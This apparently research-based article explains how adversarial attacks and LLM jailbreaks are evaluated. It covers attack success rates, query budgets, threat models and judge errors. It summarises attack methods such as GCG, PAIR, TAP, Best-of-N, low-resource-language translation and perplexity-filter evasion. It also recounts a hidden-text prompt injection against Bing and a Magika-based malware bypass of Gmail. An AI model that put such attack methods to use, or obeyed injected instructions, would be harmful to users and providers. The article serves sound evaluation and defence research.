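# Evaluating adversarial attacks: how reported metrics diverge from what attackers care about

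## What an attack evaluation measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In most experiments, a researcher picks a system to attack, the target model, and lists goals. Each goal is one thing an attacker might want from the system, such as one misclassified image or one answer to a forbidden request. The researcher runs the attack on every goal, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides whether it worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals on which the attack worked, and is usually the headline result.

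### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. The change to each pixel is about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces it.

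A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request it should refuse. Real jailbreaks aim at harmful content, but *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses a harmless version in which any output containing the word "purple" counts as unsafe. A jailbreak is then any prompt that makes a model write the word despite its defences. Nobody can dispute whether such an attack has worked, and the existing defences tested in the paper failed to enforce even this rule.

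In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, to divert it from its user's task. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how the computer-science professor Mark Riedl added a line of white text on a white background to a personal website, asking Bing to mention that Riedl was a time travel expert. Bing's chatbot soon did so, though it later stopped. The weakness comes from the way developers build applications on language models. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) gives the example of a translation tool that pastes a stranger's text directly after its own instructions. If that text also contains an instruction, the model has no reliable way to tell which one to follow.

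### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how a small change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, like anyone using a commercial service. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around this limit by preparing the input on a surrogate, a local model they have full access to, and then trying it on the target.

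Attacks transfer because separately trained models often make the same mistakes, but they usually succeed less often on a model other than the one they were computed on. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a network that classifies handwritten digits 89.4% of the time with attacks computed on that network, and 40.9% of the time with attacks computed on a second network, which they had trained to resist such attacks.

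### The main attack families

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the ancestor of many attacks on image classifiers. It uses the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of its error, to find out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

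x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM takes this step once. An iterative version takes many smaller steps while keeping the total change within the same ε, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that it gives better results than FGSM. Anyone who runs the iterative version has to choose the maximum number of steps, or iterations.

Attacks on images can make small changes to pixel values, but text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), appends a string of tokens to the request and replaces them one at a time, using the gradient to shortlist replacements that make a compliant reply more likely. The search needs white-box access, but the resulting strings also work to some degree on closed models.

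Other attacks on language models need only the target's replies. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, based on the target's reply. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several branches of rewrites at once and drops the unpromising ones. Template attacks put every request into the same fixed list of wrappers, such as a role-play or an encoding, and stop when the list runs out. Best-of-N submits random variations of the request until one succeeds or it has made N attempts.

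These families use different resources. GCG needs a lot of computation on a model the attacker already has. PAIR and TAP need calls to two models, while Best-of-N needs many calls to the target and hardly anything else. A limit on any one of these resources favours the attacks that use little of it.

### From a single rate to a curve

Suppose there are n goals, and write sᵢ = 1 if the attack succeeds on goal i and sᵢ = 0 if it fails. Then

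ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a success the same whether it took one query or every query allowed, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this hides with two models asked to write a libellous piece about a well-known person. The first writes it immediately, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models get an ASR of 100%.

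The obvious fix is to report the rate with a budget, which is the most an attack may use on one goal, in a stated unit. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in target calls, which are queries that the target model answers. It defines ASR@B as the share of goals for which at least one of the first B replies satisfies the judge. Plotting this share for every budget from one call up to B gives a success-budget curve. The curve never falls, because a goal reached within one budget also counts as reached within any larger budget.

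In this invented example, two attacks, X and Y, each get up to ten calls on each of the same five goals. The table shows the call on which each attack first succeeded for each goal.

| Goal | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | never | 8 |
| 5 | never | never |

Which attack is better depends on the budget. With a budget of two calls, X has reached three of the five goals and Y none, so ASR@2 is 60% for X and 0% for Y. By five calls Y has reached goals 1 and 2, which puts it at 40%, and at six calls both attacks are at 60%. At eight calls Y reaches a fourth goal and rises to 80%, where it stays, while X is still at 60%.

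He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls, counting the full budget for any goal the attack never reaches. For X that is (1 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 4.8 calls, and for Y it is (3 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10) / 5 = 6.2. So X uses fewer calls on average, even though Y ends with the higher success rate.

The ranking of real attacks also reverses as the number of calls grows. He et al. ran eleven attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests at five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, a margin of nine requests compared with TAP's earlier 34. A single template from CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, succeeded on 62% with one call, and PAIR and Best-of-N needed more than ten calls to match it.

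The crossover does not occur on every target. Against GPT-4o with the same 100 calls, TAP finished at 85.0% and Best-of-N at 54.5%. A success-budget curve therefore describes a specific combination of attack, target and judge rather than the attack alone.

### Three questions for one number

People run attack evaluations to find out which of two attacks is better, whether a defence holds, or how much risk a deployed system carries. They often use the same figure to answer all three of these different questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that researchers routinely use attack success rates (ASRs) to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a mitigation worked, or that a new jailbreak outperforms earlier ones.

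They object that an attack success rate only estimates an underlying probability of success, and that two estimates are worth comparing only if they are accurate and estimate comparable things. They draw a parallel with medicine, where no one would declare a new drug superior because its two-year survival rate beat the old drug's three-year rate, however large the trial. Comparing one jailbreak's success after 100 calls with another's after five looks like the same mistake.

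An evaluator can tell which of two attacks is better only if both face the same goals, target, judge and budget. Published figures often don't meet this condition, for good reasons. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published jailbreaks into runnable code, keeps each attack in its original paper's configuration to reproduce the original result. It therefore warns that ASR alone is not enough to compare attacks with very different budgets.

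Whether a defence holds is a harder thing to establish, since the claim covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put it in terms of bounds: an attack gives a lower bound on how far an opponent can push a model, and the true worst case may be much worse. A high success rate is enough to sink a defence, but a low one may only mean that the attack was weak. The results of He and colleagues contain a stark case. On one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, an attack called Rainbow Teaming scored 0% with 100 calls per request. ReNeLLM, which has a language model reword the request and nest it in a scenario, scored 97% on the same model with the same allowance. An evaluator who had run only Rainbow Teaming could have reported that the model was secure.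 (How strong the attacker in such a test should be, and whether there should be any spending limit at all, is a matter of dispute.)

Risk is broader still. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a measure of how far an event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. An ASR doesn't estimate how many people will attempt the attack, and it gives every goal the same weight regardless of the harm that would follow. It also leaves out whether the attack is worth the effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from conventional security, meaning the effort an adversary must expend to break a system. In their view, a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it brings in.

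The 96.0% that Best-of-N scored against the small Llama model puts it ahead of TAP for an attacker with 100 calls per request, but not for one with five. The score is also a decisive test of the model's own training to refuse, since almost every request got through. But it is close to useless as a measure of risk until someone specifies the deployment, because the measured rate would be the same whether the model ran on the attacker's private machine or as a company's online service. On a private machine, the attacker can make 100 calls unobserved and at little cost. With an online service, the attacker would have to deal with the rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions that He and colleagues cite as their reason for counting target calls.

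### Where the complaint began

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem before jailbreaks existed. They usually compared iterative attacks by giving each the same number of iterations. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argued in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that this practice is unfair and "misaligned with what adversaries care about". Attackers have no fixed number of iterations, so one with no deadline will keep going for as long as more iterations bring more success, and one short of time or computing power will choose the attack that succeeds most often within that limit. One attack's iterations can also take much longer than another's, so equal counts can mean very unequal running times. When Suya and colleagues compared attacks by running time, some of the rankings changed.

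Comparing attacks at a fixed number of iterations has the advantage that an iteration count is the same on every computer, whereas running time depends on the hardware, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, distinguish research on real security vulnerabilities from research that seeks scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state which they are doing. Fixing the number of iterations may suit the second kind, for example when a researcher wants to know how much an algorithm gains from each step. But the resulting ranking can mislead readers who use it to judge which attack a real opponent would choose.

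The concern applies to language models as well as image classifiers. Rando and colleagues think evaluation is even harder for language models, because a harmful answer is much more difficult to define than a wrong label. According to He and colleagues, most jailbreak studies lead with a success rate and often ignore the budget the attack needed to achieve it.

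## Describing the attacker: access, knowledge and constraints

An evaluator has to decide who the attacker is before choosing a sensible budget. A threat model records that decision by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adds the question of who moves first, which is easy to forget. If attackers must settle on a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, whereas a defender who moves first needs a model that withstands methods nobody has seen yet.

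A threat model can be wrong in either direction. If it gives the attacker too little, the evaluator may pass a system that a real opponent could break. If it gives the attacker too much, the system's owner may pay for protection that isn't worth having. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out the price of overestimating the attacker. Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the normal model is right a fraction A of the time, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and robust training lowers its accuracy by z. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the normal model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

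z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is then worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, even before counting the cost of training it. An owner who wrongly believed that 5% of inputs were attacks would accept a loss of up to 4.75 points, and could end up with a worse system than the original. The break-even point moves if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. For example, a lender can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has already moved abroad.

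### What "black-box" leaves out

Most papers describe the attacker's access as white-box or black-box, but they don't agree on what the terms mean. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) collects some of the definitions, which differ even on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data. One black-box attacker has no data for building a surrogate, while another starts with ready-made local models for the same task. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore come from attackers with very different resources.

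Suya and colleagues replace the labels with four separate questions about the attacker:

- Can they query the target before the final attempt? Someone writing malware may have no way to query the scanner on a victim's computer.
- How much does each query return? A classifier may give only the predicted label, scores for the few likeliest labels (known as top-k), or a score for every label.
- How closely does their data match the data behind the target? The two may overlap completely, partly or not at all.
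- Do they have enough data to train a useful model of their own?

An attacker who downloads a public model trained on the same kind of images as the target gets much of the benefit of that data without having any of it, which complicates questions about what data the attacker has.

When Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks by these questions, most fell into a few combinations. Only one attack was explicitly designed for a target that returns top-k scores, although commercial services commonly work this way. Clarifai's image models, for example, return scores for at most 200 labels. No attack assumed an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembled the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can gather loosely similar pictures from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private training set.

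These gaps can make a system look safer than it is. Suya and colleagues tested this on a target that reveals only its top score. They adapted the Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and normally uses the score for every label. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted version clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the predicted label, mostly did better still. An attacker who sees a score can ignore it, so the extra information can't actually be a disadvantage. An evaluator who tested such a service only with attacks built for top-k scores would have underestimated the danger.

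Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence appears to hold up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, and they treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. Readers can easily check any table of results for it, because an attacker with more access should never do worse than one with less.

### Comparing attacks with equal knowledge

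Unequal knowledge can also make a new attack look like an advance when it isn't one. ODS-RGF, an attack on image classifiers, uses surrogate models to decide which changes to try on the target. The paper that introduced it compared it with the Square Attack, which had no surrogates. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 2,317, so the new method seemed to cut the number of queries nearly in half.

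Suya and colleagues combined the Square Attack with the same four surrogate models in a simple way. They first tried a transfer attack on every image, then ran the Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack had failed. This combination, Hybrid-Square, needed 117 queries on average, less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. It also succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

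The surrogates evidently helped a great deal, and the original comparison had credited that benefit to the new algorithm. Suya had also published a combination similar to Hybrid-Square, with other colleagues, before ODS-RGF appeared. Anyone proposing an attack that needs an extra resource should therefore give the same resource to the older attacks and make a reasonable effort to use it well. Otherwise the result shows that surrogates help, which is useful to know, but not that the new algorithm is better.

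### What real attackers do

Many researchers suspect that academic threat models assume too strong an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real incidents in which someone had used gradients or adversarial examples. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, human experts had to examine about 9,000 phishing pages that the system was uncertain about. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

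This is suggestive, but the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. A well-made adversarial example could leave a detector confidently wrong, and such a page would never have reached the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that their evidence can't settle whether real attackers compute gradients, and write "We cannot prove it (yet)". Little new evidence has appeared since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for what attackers have actually done.

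Their other two cases show why an attacker might not bother. Facebook's spam detector combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The early layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as sending many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer may get no feedback that an algorithm could use. Testing only the deep-learning model would assume that the attacker had already got past every earlier layer.

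In the remaining case, a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. Query counts alone do not measure the time and skill that went into either entry.

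For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack needs. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system that let outsiders submit inputs, whether or not they could also access the model.

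Just over half of the respondents either allowed outsiders no queries (36.5%) or set no limit (15.6%). Another 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier survey needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

The mismatch is smaller than it looks. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000 or sets no limit. In total, 24.1% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, so such an attack would fit within the query limits of roughly a quarter of these systems. It would exceed the limits of the 52% that allowed fewer than 100 queries or none. The rest either fell in the middle range or didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they studied are possible in practice, even though researchers often assume too much access.

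Their survey also provides little evidence about chatbots. They recruited in the spring and early summer of 2023 and did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. A public chatbot has to accept queries from strangers, so it is ordinary to assume that an attacker has query access. White-box access is also an ordinary assumption for open-weight language models, since anyone can download and inspect them.

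### When white-box access was realistic

The strongest case against dismissing white-box attacks is a model used in Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) examines Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. The researchers, most of them at Google, confirmed that Gmail was running the public version with the same weights. Anyone could therefore compute gradients on an exact copy of the model Gmail was using.

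One attack on the file-type classifier Magika adapts GCG, which replaces tokens in a language model's input, to change bytes in a file instead. On seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time while leaving each file valid and working. The attacker wants a malicious file to be sent to a scanner built for a different file type.

Fooling Magika is only part of getting malware through Gmail. To demonstrate the whole attack, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. They removed its file extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, and altered the file to get past older tools for identifying file types. Gmail then delivered it to a second account that they controlled. The missing extension might stop some recipients from opening the file, although it opened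 normally on one version of Ubuntu Linux. The experiment shows that malware could get through Gmail this way, but the 90% figure covers only the step of fooling Magika.

Keeping the weights secret would have given only limited protection. When the researchers attacked a retrained version of Magika through a single surrogate model, they succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with 90% when they used the weights directly. Training more surrogates brought the success rate close to that of the direct attack. The researchers eventually developed a stronger defence, which Google put into production. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against it.

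The attacker's access can depend on a decision by the defender, here the decision to deploy a model whose weights were public. None of this shows that a criminal had ever used the method. An evaluator can use a survey to learn how often white-box access occurs in general, but must check what a particular system's owner has published to find out whether it applies to that system.

Reports from 2026 on what attackers are doing mostly concern their use of AI as a tool rather than adversarial attacks on AI models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attackers' misuse of AI, including Google's own Gemini, and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes a shift towards attacks that run by themselves. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one autonomous framework exploited flaws without any human input. Patches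 for those flaws already existed, which is consistent with attackers preferring known weaknesses to new methods.

But the reports weaken another common assumption, that an attacker's time and expertise are scarce. Human skill decided the phishing contest, and an attack that took an expert several days in 2021 may now take an agent much less time. A threat model that rules out an attack because it is laborious needs to specify who or what would do the work.

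### Limits on the input

A threat model also has to say what the attacker may submit. Most research on image classifiers gives the attacker a randomly chosen image and allows any change up to a fixed size ε, measured by a formula that compares pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues traced this rule through more than fifty papers on defences and could not connect it to any realistic threat. They set out five kinds of limit that an attacker might face instead:

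- The change must be indistinguishable from the original to a person.
- The content must survive. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, as long as viewers can still follow the fight.
- The input must not arouse suspicion, for example when a disguised person has to walk past a security guard.
- The input must carry a particular payload, but the attacker can build it from scratch. Spam has to contain its advertisement, and malware has to run.
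- Anything goes. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face has nobody to deceive except the phone.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Being hard to notice often helps, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to notice, but it changes most pixel values and so counts as a large change. Two altered images can also be the same pixel distance from the original even though one looks nearly identical to it and the other is plainly damaged. Changing ε can't fix this, because any value allows some obvious changes and excludes some invisible ones.

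In the best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, rather than alter it slightly as many papers imagine. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Car makers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over. A classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well could make the car more dangerous.

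The small-change rule is still useful for measuring how fragile a model is. Nasr and colleagues counted the bytes they changed in each file, though they explained that malware writers have no reason to care about this number. A file with 1,000 altered bytes serves the attacker as well as one with a few if it still runs, since nobody looks at the bytes. The researchers kept the count because it let them compare defences, and because a model that fails after a handful of changes is clearly weak. Their real constraint was that the file had to open and do its work.

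### How natural must a jailbreak look?

Text has no equivalent of pixel distance, and jailbreaks range from polite persuasion to strings of gibberish. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a limit based on how plausible the text is. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, books, code and Reddit. From the counts they estimate how likely one token is to follow another:

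P(b after a) = (times a is followed by b) / (times a occurs)

They add one to every count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

If every pair had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects a prompt when a window's perplexity reaches 38,276. This threshold lets through 99.9% of genuine text, so it catches only very strange sequences.

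Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten small open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request. PRS does too, but it also wraps the request in a template and improves the string through random replacements. Both tend to produce gibberish, and the filter stopped almost all of their original attacks. The other three are meant to produce readable text. PAIR rewrites the request, AutoDAN writes a passage to go before it, and BEAST adds text after it.

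The researchers then adapted each attack to the filter. For PRS and GCG, this mainly meant allowing only token replacements that the filter would accept. The table gives the average success rate over the ten models.

| Attack | Designed to read naturally? | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
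| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

PRS, the strongest attack, lost only seven points on average and still did far better than the attacks designed to read naturally. The drop varied by model, with PRS falling from 82% to 63% on Llama2-7b but barely changing on several others. An evaluator who had tried only the original versions of the attacks would have concluded that the filter defeats PRS.

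This limit has a firmer basis than pixel distance because a provider can impose it, and the chipmaker Nvidia recommends perplexity checks for production systems. But the filter checks only neighbouring pairs, not whether the whole passage makes sense, so a prompt that passes may still seem odd to a human reader. The limit also depends on language, and a company with Finnish customers could not use it as it stands. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the harmful requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish and 29.0% in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese.

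A stricter threshold would constrain the attacker more. When the researchers set the filter to accept only 95% of genuine text, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b. But the filter would also reject about one in twenty ordinary prompts, which few providers could accept. The realistic limit on the attacker therefore depends on how many legitimate users the provider is willing to inconvenience.

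The same filter applies to all five attackers, but they don't all need the same access to the model. PRS needs the probabilities the model assigns to its next words to tell whether each replacement has brought the model closer to complying, while PAIR needs only the written reply. The 82% for PRS and the 13% for PAIR would therefore not be a fair guide to which attack is the greater threat to a chat service that returns only text.

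### A threat-model form

A short form is enough to keep these assumptions visible. The example below describes an invented system, a second-hand marketplace whose image classifier blocks photographs of ivory. The last column gives the evaluator's reason for believing each entry, which makes guesses easier to spot.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | To sell an ivory carving. Any permitted label will do. | Listings that moderators removed |
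| What access do they have? | They can upload photographs, up to 20 a day per account. | Site rules |
| What does each upload return? | "Published" or "refused", with no score. | The upload page |
| What do they know about the model? | They don't have the weights, but could guess which public model the site started from. | Engineering records |
| What data do they have? | Thousands of photographs from public listings, which partly overlap with the training data. | A search of the site |
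| What limits the photograph? | Buyers must recognise the carving. Visible changes are fine. | Past listings that sold |
| What can they spend? | One evening and two accounts, so 40 uploads per carving. | A guess from the usual price of $300 |
| Who moves first? | The site, which retrains its model every month. | Retraining schedule |
| Is there an easier way? | Post a harmless photograph and send buyers the real one privately. | Complaints from users |

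With these answers, the evaluator can rule out attacks that need scores or thousands of queries. The test should include transfer attacks prepared on public models and attacks that use only the "published" or "refused" response, all within 40 uploads. It should allow cropping, odd lighting and cluttered backgrounds, with no limit on pixel distance. If the site ever releases its model, the evaluator will need to include white-box attacks again. The upload budget is the least certain answer because it is a guess, so the evaluator should report success at 10, 40 and 100 uploads. The private photograph is also a reason for the site to examine its messaging system before paying for a better classifier.

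## Defining success by the attacker's goal

The ivory seller in the threat-model form needs the site to publish a photograph in which buyers can still recognise the carving. An evaluator who counted every published photograph as a success would include some too blurred to sell the carving. Tests of language models often have the same fault, because checking whether a model refused is much easier than checking whether its answer would help an attacker.

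### When "no refusal" counts as success

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the definition of success matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies with several judges. One was a keyword check, which counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. Another was a language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to look for a specific and convincing answer.

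One of the attacks translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with relatively little training text, and then translates the replies back into English. Across the three models, the keyword check counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while the Qwen3 judge counted four (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword check and last under the Qwen3 judge.

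The researchers read one reply to each request by Vicuna, one of the models. In 31 of the 50 replies, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal, but they don't answer the attacker's question.

The disagreement alone does not show which judge is right, because the two define success differently and either could apply its own definition badly. Reading the replies provides separate evidence against the keyword check, but nobody compared the Qwen3 judge with human labels in this experiment, so the true rate could be higher than 2.7%. Qwen3 is also not always the stricter judge. When the attack used persuasion on Vicuna, Qwen3 counted all 50 requests as successes, while the keyword check counted 46. Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasive prompts, which is a reason to be wary of its verdicts on them.

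### Scoring the answer

The Qwen3 judge followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge first decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates how specific the reply is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

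The result lies between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. An incoherent answer rated 1 for each gets 0, the same as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

Souly and colleagues tested this rule and several older judges on 1,361 replies that five people had rated, treating the median rating as correct. The table shows how far some of the judges' scores were from the median on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks by effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the ranking from the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

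| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The keyword check inflated the scores and also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, so it would be a poor guide even for someone who only wanted to know which attack was best.

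Published examples can mislead in the same way. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of what looked like a dangerous answer. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the replies in full, and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

### Whether the answer is correct

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few evaluators have the expertise to tell good weapons advice from bad. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They made a model refuse these questions, either by giving it a standing instruction or by training it further. Then they attacked the model and marked its answers. If the original model gets a share B of the questions right, and the jailbroken model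 gets a share J right among those it answers, then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. After PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting the request, it lost more than 90% of that accuracy and got only about 8% of its answers right. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. A simple counter-instruction removed the refusals without reducing accuracy, so the loss must have come from the attacks and not from the original instruction to refuse. An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate how much accuracy the model would lose.

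The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking the model to count bombs, and compared the results with versions about harmless things such as unicorns. PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack.

More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed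 the least.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results. Most of the 28 jailbreaks put the question in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Zhu and colleagues all worked at Anthropic and tested only Claude models. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a jailbreak will make a current model's answers worse. The tax may still be large for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%.

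### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can pass a failure. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it passes. Suppose the attack really succeeds on a share a of the goals, with one attempt at each. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge will then report, on average,

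expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term is the real successes that the judge recognises, and the second is the failures that it lets through.

In one example, two systems are equally vulnerable, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The same judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply that in 100 replies from system A, the judge correctly counted 38 of the 50 successful attacks and wrongly counted 8 of the 50 failed ones as successes. For system B, it correctly counted 45 and wrongly counted 15.

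| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge passes | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Mistakes in total | 12 + 8 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |

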